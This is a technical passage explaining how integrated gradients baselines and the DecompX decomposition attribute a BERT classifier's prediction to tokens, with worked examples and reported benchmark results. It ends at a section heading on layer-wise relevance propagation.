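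A user can also compare the review with many real ones instead of looking for one blank text. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys methods of this kind. The best known, Expected Gradients, draws baselines at random, typically from the data, computes integrated gradients from each, and averages the results. In the product example, averaging over (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives scores of 0.75 and 1.25. The scores now add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines. Shapley Integrated Gradients constructs a set of baselines that imitates the groupings used to define the Shapley value.

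Methods that average over a collection of real texts depend less on any single baseline, and they use inputs that are familiar to the classifier. The user still has to choose the collection. *FRInGe* reports that in particle physics, averaging over background events can give more meaningful scores than using zeros. Film reviews have no equivalent of a background event, which is a natural example of "nothing happened".

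Text adds an alignment problem. The path joins the embedding of the third token in one review to that of the third token in another, even though the two tokens have no particular relation. Reviews also differ in length, so the shorter one needs padding, which brings back the problems of [PAD].

Using the mean embedding as the baseline takes less compute than averaging scores over several baselines, because it needs only one path. In a nonlinear network, however, averaging the vectors before computing the scores is not the same as averaging the scores. The mean of 50,000 word vectors is also not itself a word, and in BERTAgent this baseline gave the least neutral outputs on long texts.

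### Tokens and positions that stay fixed

Integrated gradients gives a token a score of zero when its vector equals its baseline, however the network uses that token, so readers of a heat map can easily mistake the zero for a finding. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients inside single transformer layers, and one of its baselines starts every token at the vector of the token under study. That token doesn't move along the path, so its contribution to itself is always zero. To replace that zero, *LIG* takes the contribution computed from a zero baseline and rescales it by the ratio of the other tokens' total scores under the two baselines.

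Users often want special tokens to score zero. Aghababaei and colleagues kept [CLS], the separator and any real padding unchanged in every baseline, which gives those tokens a score of zero. This is the natural choice for someone who wants to divide the difference in output among the words, because even an empty review would have a [CLS] token. If the baseline also zeroes [CLS], that token receives part of the difference, and the words' scores change as a result.

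The baseline has the same number of tokens as the input. For "Slow but deeply moving.", it is a blank text with five tokens between its markers. The scores therefore leave out any effect of length, even if the classifier uses length as a clue, for example because long reviews in its training data tended to be favourable.

Position vectors need more care, because BERT's code applies layer normalisation to the sum of a token's word, position and sentence vectors. Multiplying a vector z by t multiplies its mean m and its standard deviation s by t as well, so

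LN(tz) = γ ⊙ (tz − tm) / (ts) + β = LN(z)

If the path starts with the whole sum at zero and the software takes gradients before this normalisation, the twelve layers receive the same vectors at every point after the start. The output therefore stays constant along the rest of the path, and the contributions from each token's coordinates sum to 0. The completeness check would detect this failure.

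A user can avoid this problem by moving only the word vector and keeping the position and sentence vectors at their real values. The scores then reflect the choice of words at given positions. Starting the path after the normalisation also works, but with a zero baseline the position vector moves too, so a token gets some credit for its position as well as its identity.

### How much the baseline matters in measurements

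Aghababaei and colleagues also tested how well the scores from each baseline identified the words that BERTAgent relied on. They used 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDB film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. All tests used 300 integration steps. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the change in output after removing the highest-scoring words, so a larger value is better. Another, sufficiency, is the change after keeping only those words, so a smaller value is better.

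Zeros, [PAD] and the mean performed almost equally on both measures, while [MASK] did consistently worse by a small but statistically significant margin. A third measure was the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual difference in output. [MASK] did best on it, zeros came close behind, and [PAD] and the mean did worst. [MASK]'s result on this measure means only that the path from it is easy to integrate numerically, not that it is a good reference. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros, which did well on all three measures.

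This result is only partly reassuring, because it concerns one RoBERTa model with an unusual task, and averages over hundreds of texts can hide large changes in the ranking for a single review. The test may also favour some baselines. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that, for image models, the value that replaces removed features can give particular attribution methods an advantage.

The choice of baseline can matter far more in image recognition. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed integrated gradients for 500 ImageNet photographs from three baselines. They scored the results with DiffID, which is the model's average confidence as parts of the input are added back in order of importance (insertion), minus its average confidence as parts are removed in the same order (deletion). Higher is better. Integrated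 gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an image of the mean colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score, so the small differences in BERTAgent don't guarantee small differences in another classifier.

### Points that match no word

Even with a good baseline, integrated gradients takes most of its gradients at points that don't match any real token. A BERT vocabulary is a set of 30,000 separate points in a 768-dimensional space, and the midpoint between "moving" and [MASK] is generally not one of them. With a zero baseline, the points on the path are scaled-down copies of the word's embedding, which don't belong to any word either. Training adjusted the network's outputs at the embeddings of real tokens but didn't directly constrain its outputs at the points in between.

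Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their method starts at the word and works back towards the baseline, [PAD]. At each step it picks an anchor from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The anchor usually can't be the next point, because every coordinate has to move steadily from the word's value to the baseline's. The method therefore keeps the anchor's coordinates that lie between those two values and replaces the others with a small step towards the baseline.

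For example, suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and there are 4 steps. An anchor at (3, 2.5) has an acceptable first coordinate, but its second lies outside the range from 2 to 0, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The next point on the path is therefore (3, 1.5), but the search continues from the anchor at (3, 2.5). The greedy version of the method chooses the neighbour that needs the least alteration, while another version chooses the one with the most acceptable coordinates.

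Sanyal and Ren tested this on three models and three sets of film reviews. They measured the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word. They also measured comprehensiveness, defined here as the fall in the predicted label's probability after the top 20% of words are removed. The table compares the straight path with their greedy version.

| Model and data | Distance, straight | Distance, greedy | Comprehensiveness, straight | Comprehensiveness, greedy |
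|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.379 | 0.256 | 0.182 | 0.319 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.333 | 0.287 | 0.107 | 0.221 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.305 | 0.251 | 0.203 | 0.267 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.222 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.708 | 0.484 | 0.226 | 0.198 |
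| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.677 | 0.465 | 0.149 | 0.148 |

Sanyal and Ren's method substantially improves comprehensiveness for BERT and DistilBERT. They report that it beats the alternatives on every metric in eight of the nine settings, but their tables don't fully support this. For instance, Gradient×Input beat both versions of their method on sufficiency for BERT on all three datasets.

It is less clear that closeness to real words produced those gains. For RoBERTa, the greedy path cut the distance by nearly a third on all three datasets, but comprehensiveness fell slightly each time. For DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, the distance fell by only 5%, yet comprehensiveness rose by almost a quarter. If the main fault of the straight path were that its points lie far from real words, we would expect larger cuts in distance to bring larger gains. Aghababaei and colleagues left the method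 out of their comparison because of the computation it requires and the lack of a consistent gain on RoBERTa.

Changing the path cannot entirely remove the problem, because completeness requires a continuous path, and any continuous path between two separate words crosses the space between them. Discretized Integrated Gradients takes its gradients near words and skips the space between them, so it misses any sharp change in the output there. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces the points more regularly by marking equal steps along the straight line and then looking for an anchor word near each mark.

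### One word at a time, or one pattern at a time

The straight path changes every word of the review at once, so at the halfway point the network receives a text in which no word is intact. Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, changes one word at a time. As Aghababaei and colleagues describe it, the method gives each word its own baseline, a copy of the text in which [MASK] replaces only that word. For each word, it computes integrated gradients from that copy to the full text.

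If we score each input by moving it from its baseline while the others stay at their actual values, the scores may not add up to the change in output. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 1 raises the output by 2, and so does moving x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 2. The scores total 4, twice the output, because each input gets full credit for a product that needs both.

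Completeness still holds along each word's own path, so the sum of a word's 768 coordinates equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. This difference is the word's occlusion score, which takes one extra run of the classifier and no gradients. The path can affect the score only if the user combines the coordinates in some other way, such as with the L2 norm.

In tests on BERTAgent that used zeros in place of [MASK], Sequential Integrated Gradients took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients. It improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about ten tokens and did not improve sufficiency.

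Spectral Integrated Gradients, which Kim and colleagues developed for images, changes the order in which the path adds information. (Papers abbreviate the Sequential, Spectral and Shapley variants all as SIG.) The method treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns. The path adds the largest patterns first. In a photograph these tend to be broad shapes, with fine texture and noise coming later. A setting called the overlap controls how much the patterns enter at the same time, and as it approaches 1 the path becomes the ordinary straight line.

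For text, Kim and colleagues used a matrix of token embeddings and measured DiffID on 500 test examples in each of four settings.

| Method | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT-base, SST-2 | BERT-base, IMDb | BERT-large, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.2382 | 0.2383 | 0.2152 | 0.1947 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2720 | 0.2676 | 0.2276 | 0.1616 |
| Spectral, overlap 0.1 | 0.2140 | 0.2251 | 0.1590 | 0.1752 |
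| Spectral, overlap 0.9 | 0.2713 | 0.2688 | 0.2226 | 0.1642 |

The spectral order made the results worse in three of the four settings, and the method matched integrated gradients only where its path was almost straight. Kim and colleagues conclude that the largest patterns in a matrix of token embeddings don't generally carry the main meaning, and present their method as a method for images.

The last column is less favourable to integrated gradients itself. Gradient×Input, which uses a single gradient at the real text, scored 0.1947 on BERT-large, against 0.1616 for integrated gradients. That gap is about as large as the biggest lead integrated gradients had elsewhere. This may be because blending hundreds of tokens at once takes a deep network through regions where its gradients are erratic. But on BERT-base, integrated gradients scored slightly higher on the same kind of review, and the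 comparison has no margins of error. These results show that averaging along a path can make a ranking worse, but they don't establish when it does.

### Choosing without a right answer

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because of the baseline. In ordinary use nobody knows the correct scores, so there is no criterion for choosing a baseline. Picking the one with the most convincing heat map selects for plausibility rather than correctness. Test results can also conflict. In the tests on BERTAgent, the [MASK] baseline ranked first on one measure and last on two others.

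A user can at least report the baseline vectors, the tokens and positions that stayed fixed, and the classifier's output at the baseline. If that output is far from neutral, the scores leave a large part of the prediction unexplained. Sometimes the baseline follows from the question. To explain why "Slow but deeply moving." came out positive when "Slow but deeply dull." did not, a user can take the second review as the baseline. If each adjective is a single token, the whole difference in output is then attributed to the one word that changed.

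If there is no clear reason to prefer one baseline, it makes sense to compute the scores from several, such as zeros, [PAD] and [MASK], and compare the rankings. Suppose "moving" ranks first with all three, while "but" ranks second with zeros and last with [MASK]. The user can then name "moving" as the main evidence with some confidence and should treat the role of "but" as unsettled. Averaging the three rankings would put "but" in the middle and hide the disagreement. Even the agreement about "moving" is not proof, because all three calculations blend the whole text with the baseline along a straight line and could share any errors this causes.

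## How DecompX splits a prediction among tokens

DecompX divides a label's logit itself among the tokens, so it needs no baseline. It grew out of earlier attempts to trace information through BERT with attention weights, and its main steps address weaknesses in those attempts.

### From attention weights to vector norms

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures how much token j contributes to token i in each attention head. The head uses matrices and biases to turn token j's vector xⱼ into a new vector f(xⱼ), which it multiplies by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. The paper takes the norm of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) as the contribution, because the weight alone doesn't reflect the length of f(xⱼ).

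The two measures differ greatly for some tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues ran the twelve-layer BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator token received very large attention weights but contributed little by the new measure. Its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), while for ordinary words vector length and weight were almost unrelated (−0.06). When a head has nothing useful to collect, it seems to attend to the separator, where its attention has little effect. A heat map of attention weights would make the separator look like major evidence.

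The residual connection also adds a token's old vector to the output of attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included this connection and the layer normalisation that follows it in their analysis. They compared the norm of the part of the new vector that comes from other tokens with the norm of the part that comes from the token itself. In BERT-base, other tokens supplied 19% on average, whereas the attention weights alone would give 97%. Each attention block therefore mostly preserves a token's vector and mixes in a little from other tokens.

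### Multiplying the layers

These norms describe one layer at a time. From the second layer on, the vectors that enter attention already mix several input tokens, so a score for an input token has to combine all the layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, does this by multiplying matrices. For each layer, it averages the attention weights over the heads to get a table A, and then computes

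Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term represents the residual connection. Rollout treats row i of Â as the proportions in which token i's new vector draws on the old vectors. Multiplying the tables of all the layers gives the proportions for the whole network, and the row for [CLS] contains the token scores.

Suppose a text has only two tokens, [CLS] and "moving", and the network has two layers. After the first layer, "moving" makes up 20% of the [CLS] vector and 90% of its own. In the second layer, the new [CLS] vector comes 60% from the old one and 40% from the vector for "moving". The score for "moving" is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48.

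Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In the last layer, rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. Rollout did much worse on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where its correlation with the input gradients was 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions. One is the equal split between attention and the residual connection, which looks very inaccurate for BERT given the 19% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

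Two methods from 2022, GlobEnc and ALTI, kept the multiplication but improved the values in the tables. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) used vector norms that cover both residual connections and both layer normalisations in each layer. They found that including more of the network doesn't always help. On sentences from film reviews, norms that included attention and the first residual connection had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Gradient×Input scores. Adding the first layer normalisation lowered the correlation to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. Agreement with another attribution method is weak evidence of faithfulness, but these large changes show that the scores are sensitive to which components are included.

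ALTI comes from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They had two objections to the usual L2 norm. It ignores a vector's direction, and because it squares each entry, the few coordinates in which these models have unusually large values dominate it. ALTI instead measures how close a part T is to the full output y of the attention block:

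contribution of T = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI then scales the contributions so that they add up to 1 and multiplies the layers' contribution matrices together, as rollout does.

For example, let y = (5, 1) be the sum of the parts (3, 3) and (2, −2). Their L2 norms are about 4.2 and 2.8, which gives the first part 60% of the credit and the second 40%. ALTI subtracts each part's L1 distance from y, 4 and 6, from ‖y‖₁ = 6. The contributions are therefore 2 and 0, and the first part gets all the credit. Neither result shows that the second part raised the first coordinate by 2 and lowered the second by 2.

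### What one number per pair of tokens loses

Modarressi and colleagues designed DecompX to correct three faults that GlobEnc and ALTI share. In their view, the worst is that both methods reduce each part to a single number before combining the layers. *FrugalPrompt*, a 2025 paper on shortening prompts for large language models, also says that this reduction could make GlobEnc lose information.

If a two-coordinate [CLS] vector is the sum of (3, 0) from "slow" and (0, 3) from "moving", each token gets half the credit because the norms are equal. If the next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix that keeps only the second coordinate, everything left comes from "moving". Rollout still assigns half of it to "slow" because its tables discard the vectors' directions.

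Rollout also can't represent cancellation, because its numbers are never negative. The word "but" might reach the [CLS] vector by two routes, contributing (2, 0) through one and (−2, 0) through the other. The network adds these vectors and gets zero, while rollout adds two positive proportions and gives the word a positive score.

Another fault of GlobEnc and ALTI is that they omit the feed-forward networks, which contain about two thirds of the weights in each layer of BERT-base. GlobEnc follows only the residual connection around these networks, because the activation function prevents a simple split of their output. That output still slightly affects GlobEnc's scores through the standard deviation in the second layer normalisation. ALTI stops at the attention block, so it excludes even this effect.

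GlobEnc and ALTI also stop before the classification head, so their scores measure what went into the final [CLS] vector, regardless of which label the head predicts from it. Swapping the head's weights for "positive" and "negative" would reverse every prediction but leave the heat maps unchanged. Modarressi and colleagues give an example from MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Both methods gave high scores to the words "or bolted" in a pair that the model had labelled as entailment, although those words mattered for the contradiction label instead.

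### Passing the parts through attention and normalisation

DecompX keeps whole vectors instead of norms. At every layer it writes the vector of token i as a sum over the N input tokens:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ

The decomposed vector xᵢₖ is the part of token i's vector that DecompX assigns to input token k, so the seven tokens of "Slow but deeply moving." have 49 decomposed vectors at each layer. Before the first layer, the tokens' vectors have not mixed, so xᵢᵢ is the whole vector xᵢ and the other parts are zero. This starting vector contains the position and sentence vectors as well as the word vector, so a token's final share includes credit for its position.

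The attention step applies the same weights and matrices to each part:

zᵢₖ = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼₖ Wʰ + ωₖ b

The index h runs over the attention heads. The vector b collects the biases of all the heads, and ωₖ is the fraction of b that goes to token k under a rule explained below. Each step has its own set of fractions, which add up to 1. The sum of zᵢₖ over k exactly equals the output of the ordinary attention step.

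Suppose the representation of "moving" has picked up information from "deeply" in an earlier layer. When [CLS] attends to "moving", it receives contributions from both words. DecompX keeps these separate, while an attention weight would credit everything to the position of "moving". However, DecompX treats the attention weights α from the ordinary run as fixed numbers, so it gives tokens no credit for influencing them.

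The residual connection is a plain addition, so the parts become

uᵢₖ = xᵢₖ + zᵢₖ

Layer normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. The mean causes no difficulty, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Standard deviations don't add up in this way. DecompX uses a solution from Kobayashi and colleagues, which divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector:

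vᵢₖ = γ ⊙ (uᵢₖ − m(uᵢₖ)) / s(uᵢ) + ωₖ β

Suppose the whole vector (4, 0) is the sum of two parts, (3, 1) and (1, −1), with γ equal to 1 and β equal to 0. The whole vector has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). Subtracting each part's own mean gives (1, −1) for both, and dividing by the shared standard deviation of 2 gives (0.5, −0.5) for both. These add up to the normalised whole, (1, −1). Dividing each part by its own standard deviation, which is 1 for both, would give a total of (2, −2).

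GlobEnc and the earlier norm-based methods ignored β, while DecompX distributes it like any other bias. The equations in the DecompX paper appear to add the whole of β to every part, which would count it N times, but the accompanying text makes clear that each token should receive only its share of β.

### Splitting the activation function

The feed-forward network first multiplies each part by W₁ and adds a fraction of the bias b₁:

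hᵢₖ = vᵢₖ W₁ + ωₖ b₁

It then applies the activation function f, which acts on the whole vector hᵢ and has no natural split. DecompX computes how much f scaled each of the 3,072 entries and applies the same scaling to every token's part:

θᵢ = f(hᵢ) / hᵢ

FFNᵢₖ = (θᵢ ⊙ hᵢₖ) W₂ + ωₖ b₂

The division is entry by entry. The paper's printed version of the last equation omits W₂ from its second line, but W₂ is needed to bring the vector back from 3,072 entries to 768.

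Suppose two tokens contribute +3 and −2 to a single entry, and the activation function is ReLU, max(0, x). The contributions sum to 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the ratio of output to input is 1 and the shares stay +3 and −2. If the tokens instead contribute +2 and −3, the sum is −1 and ReLU outputs 0. The ratio is then 0, so both shares become 0.

BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so the ratio f(x)/x is this probability. At x = 1 it is 0.84, so +3 and −2 become 2.52 and −1.68, which add up to GELU's output of 0.84.

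Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. Together these conditions keep the ratio of its output to its input from being negative, so a token's share can't change sign at this step. GELU decreases over part of its negative range, which they set aside because the values there are small. The shares still keep their signs, because GELU's ratio is a probability and so is never negative.

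The layer ends with a second residual connection and a second layer normalisation, and the resulting decomposed vectors go into the next layer. Every step preserves the sum, so the parts at any point add up to the vector that the classifier computed.

Other ways of splitting the activation are also exact. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the slope of the tangent at hᵢ instead of the ratio, and adds the tangent's intercept to a separate bias term because the tangent generally doesn't pass through the origin. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a similar method for Llama and Qwen language models, splits each unit's output among the tokens in proportion to a softmax over their contributions to its input. The table applies the three rules to a GELU unit that receives +3 and −2.

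| Rule | Token with +3 | Token with −2 | Bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (DecompX) | 2.52 | −1.68 | none | 0.84 |
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 | 0.84 |
| Softmax (DePass) | 0.836 | 0.006 | none | 0.84 |

All three totals are correct apart from rounding, but the rules give the second token different shares. That token lowered the unit's input, so the ratio and tangent rules give it a negative share. The softmax rule gives every token a share with the same sign as the unit's output. The ratio rule therefore seems better suited to showing evidence against a label, although DePass can still produce negative shares elsewhere, for example when a later matrix reverses a sign.

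Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, question whether an exact decomposition is necessarily meaningful. They split the vectors of translation models into parts from the source text, the translation so far and the biases, and summarised each part by its relative length and direction. These summaries could vary more between training runs for the same language pair than between models trained on different sets of languages. The summaries also tracked translation quality better for a whole test set than for single sentences. These results don't carry over directly to DecompX, which interprets the parts with a classification head instead of lengths and angles. But they are a good reason not to assume that the shares are right just because their total is correct.

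### From the [CLS] vector to shares of each logit

After the last layer, DecompX keeps only the N parts of the [CLS] vector and passes them through the classification head. The head has the same structure as a feed-forward network, so the same rules apply. Each part goes through W_pool, the ratio for the activation function u, and W_cls, with a fraction of each bias added. The result is one number yᶜₖ for each label c and token k, with

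Σₖ yᶜₖ = yᶜ

where yᶜ is the classifier's logit for that label. Arras and colleagues call methods that redistribute the logit through the network decomposition-based, a class that also includes LRP.

The film review had logits of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". A DecompX result for it might look like this (the numbers are made up).

| Token | Share of "positive" | Share of "negative" | Difference |
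|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Slow | −0.9 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| but | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| deeply | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| moving | 1.6 | −1.1 | 2.7 |
| . | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Separator | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

GlobEnc and ALTI produce unsigned scores, so they could not show the negative share of "slow" in the "positive" column. DecompX computes the columns for all labels in a single run.

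The last column is often more useful than the other two. The probability of "positive" depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a token that added 1 to both would not change the prediction, even though it would look like strong evidence in the "positive" column. Subtracting one column from the other removes this problem, and the results still add up to the difference between the logits.

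DecompX also assigns shares to the special tokens, whereas integrated gradients assigns them none when they are kept fixed. Here the shares of the five visible tokens add up to 1.7 out of 2, so a heat map that hides the special tokens leaves out the remaining 0.3.

### Who gets the biases

BERT-base adds a bias at five points in each of its 12 layers, counting the combined attention bias as one, and at two more in the head. These 62 bias vectors don't come from any input token, so DecompX has to divide them among the tokens to decompose a logit. It divides most of them separately at every token position.

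Its rule, AbsDot, compares the bias with each token's part as it stands before the bias is added. Writing z⁰ᵢₖ for that part, the fraction for token k is

ωₖ = |b · z⁰ᵢₖ| / Σₗ |b · z⁰ᵢₗ|

If the bias is b = (1, 0) and two tokens' parts are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the parts' dot products with the bias are 3 and −1. The absolute values are 3 and 1, so the tokens get fractions of 0.75 and 0.25 of the bias. The parts become (3.75, 0) and (−0.75, 0), which add up to (3, 0), the vector that the network computes.

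Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias most affects parts that are long and lie along its direction. They considered using only the angle between the vectors, but then a part with almost no length, such as one from a padding token, could receive a large share of the bias. The absolute value keeps the fractions between 0 and 1. Without it, the dot products above would give fractions of 1.5 and −0.5, and the rule would fail if the dot products added up to zero. They describe AbsDot as a justifiable choice that did well in preliminary tests, and they allow for alternatives.

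We can't tell from the network's output which alternative is right, just as we couldn't tell from the total of 120,000 how to divide the bank's gift of 5,000 between the two investments. AbsDot would assign about 4,565 of the gift to the larger investment and 435 to the smaller one. An equal split would assign 2,500 to each. We could also list the gift separately.

The choice of bias rule can even change the sign of a token's part. If the bias in the last numerical example is (5, 0) instead of (1, 0), the fractions stay at 0.75 and 0.25, and the parts become (6.75, 0) and (0.25, 0). The second token's part was (-1, 0) before it received its quarter of the bias, so the bias alone made it positive. A small positive or negative share in a DecompX heat map may therefore reflect the bias rule more than the token.

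AbsDot's result also depends on how finely the text is divided. Suppose three tokens have dot products of 3, −1 and 2 with a bias. The first two together receive (3 + 1)/6, or two thirds, of the bias. If they were pieces of one word and the calculation treated that word as a single part from the start, the word's dot product would be 2 and it would receive only half. Adding up the shares of a word's pieces therefore preserves the total but may not give the same score as decomposing by whole words.

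The NoBias variant leaves all biases out of the shares. In the example with b = (1, 0), the parts stay at (3, 0) and (−1, 0) and add up to (2, 0) instead of (3, 0). The classifier's prediction is the same, but the shares no longer add up to the logit. Modarressi and colleagues show an MNLI example in which NoBias and AbsDot rank the tokens in the same order but differ in which ones count for and against the label. Without the biases, the separator also received a disproportionate share. In their masking tests, which use only the ranking of the tokens, the two variants did about equally well.

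Oh and Schuler avoid the choice by carrying the biases through the network as a separate vector, because they find them hard to attribute to any particular token. A classifier's heat map could likewise show one extra bar labelled "biases". This seems more honest than dividing them among the tokens, since the reader can see how much of the logit doesn't come from the text. But if the bar were large, the reader would still not know what to do with it, and the tokens' shares would no longer explain the whole logit. The problem barely arises in Llama models, because their layers have no bias vectors.

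### Memory and scope

An ordinary run of the classifier holds one vector per token. DecompX holds N vectors per token, so N² in all, and inside the feed-forward network each one has 3,072 entries. In 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, 128 tokens need

128² × 3,072 × 4 ≈ 201 million bytes

or about 200 MB. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory.

| Tokens | Decomposed vectors per layer | Memory at width 768 | Memory at width 3,072 |
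|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49 | 0.15 MB | 0.6 MB |
| 128 | 16,384 | 50 MB | 201 MB |
| 512 | 262,144 | 805 MB | 3.2 GB |

These figures cover one set of vectors for a single text. The program can discard each layer's parts once it has computed the next layer's, so memory use hardly depends on the number of layers. But a batch of eight texts with 512 tokens each, BERT's maximum, would take about 26 GB, more than the 24 GB that Modarressi and colleagues list for their machine. Since the feed-forward network treats each vector separately, a program can process the vectors in smaller groups, which saves memory but takes longer.

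The number of calculations grows too. For a text of N tokens, DecompX multiplies N times as many vectors by each matrix as an ordinary run does, so a text of 128 tokens takes very roughly as much work as 128 ordinary runs. Integrated gradients with 100 steps needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes regardless of the text's length, plus another 100 backward passes for each additional label. DecompX should therefore need less work than integrated gradients for short texts and more for long ones, although actual times depend on the software.

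DePass also has N² parts when it explains individual tokens, and it is used on models whose vectors are several times wider than BERT's. Hong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, which may be true of their shortest prompts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", but can't be true of a long document. However, their method can split each vector into any number of parts, M, instead of N. Someone who only wants to know which of ten sentences mattered could use ten parts per vector, and memory would then grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

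Modarressi and colleagues first tested DecompX on fine-tuned versions of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, using four English text classification datasets. These covered sentiment in film reviews, entailment between sentences, whether a passage answers a question, and hate speech. DecompX outscored GlobEnc, ALTI and two gradient methods in masking tests on all four datasets. Modarressi and colleagues advise further evaluation before relying on it in other languages or settings. They lacked the computing resources to test it on large language models such as GPT-2 and T5.

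The DecompX paper also outlines a version for question answering, where one head picks the first word of the answer and another picks the last. This version would pass the parts of those two words' vectors through the heads and give each input token a share in both choices, but the paper reports no results for it. Applying DecompX to a new kind of model may require new code, because it has to repeat every operation of the network on the separate parts. Integrated gradients needs only gradients, which standard software computes automatically.

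## What DecompX holds fixed, and what it misses as a result

DecompX records the attention weights, the standard deviations in the layer normalisations and the activation ratios during an ordinary run of the classifier, and then treats them as constants, although they depend on the tokens. Holding them constant makes it possible to divide the logit exactly among the tokens, but each token's share then leaves out the token's influence through these values.

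### The frozen network

If we keep the classifier's weights and biases but build in the recorded numbers as constants, we get a frozen network. It produces exactly the classifier's logits for "Slow but deeply moving.", but its logits for any other review will usually differ from the classifier's because it still uses the attention weights from the first review.

Every step of the frozen network multiplies by fixed numbers or adds fixed numbers. Attention mixes the vectors in fixed proportions. Normalisation subtracts a mean, which is a fixed weighted sum of the entries, and divides by a fixed number. The activation function multiplies each entry by a fixed ratio. A chain of such steps is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, so the logit for a given label is

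ŷ = Σₖ xₖ · gₖ + c

Here xₖ is token k's input vector to the first layer, gₖ is a fixed vector of slopes, and c is the combined effect of all the biases.

DecompX without biases passes each xₖ through these steps separately and leaves out the constants, so token k's share of the logit is xₖ · gₖ. Since gₖ is the gradient of ŷ with respect to xₖ, this share is also token k's Gradient×Input score in the frozen network. Modarressi and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their equations.

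For the GELU unit that receives +3 and −2, Gradient×Input on the frozen unit gives 2.52 and −1.68, the same shares as DecompX. Ordinary Gradient×Input uses the unit's real slope and gives 3.25 and −2.17, as the tangent rule does. The scores differ even though freezing the unit doesn't change its output.

Modarressi and colleagues describe the shares as the exact positive or negative effect of each token. This is true for the frozen network, where setting xₖ to zero lowers the output by xₖ · gₖ, whatever the other tokens are. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a zero baseline also give this score for the frozen network, though they can differ on the real one. The accuracy of DecompX therefore depends on how well the frozen network represents the real one.

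Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, criticise a related group of methods, which multiply attention weights by their gradients. They build a toy network with three attention layers, fixed weights and no biases, in which the weighted contributions in each layer add up to the output. Real networks are nonlinear and have biases, and Cui and Fan consider the assumptions of linearity and zero bias the fundamental source of error in such methods. The criticism applies less strongly to DecompX, because its frozen network reproduces the logit exactly for the given text, and its AbsDot rule divides the biases among the tokens. But the frozen network can still badly mispredict the effect of removing a token.

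The equivalence also means that some DecompX scores can be computed with much less compute. One ordinary forward pass and one backward pass through the frozen network give the shares without biases for one label, so the program doesn't need the N² decomposed vectors. AbsDot still needs them because it divides each bias according to the parts at that step. The two variants did about equally well in masking tests, so a user who only wants a ranking can probably use the variant without biases.

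### The same scores from layer-wise relevance propagation

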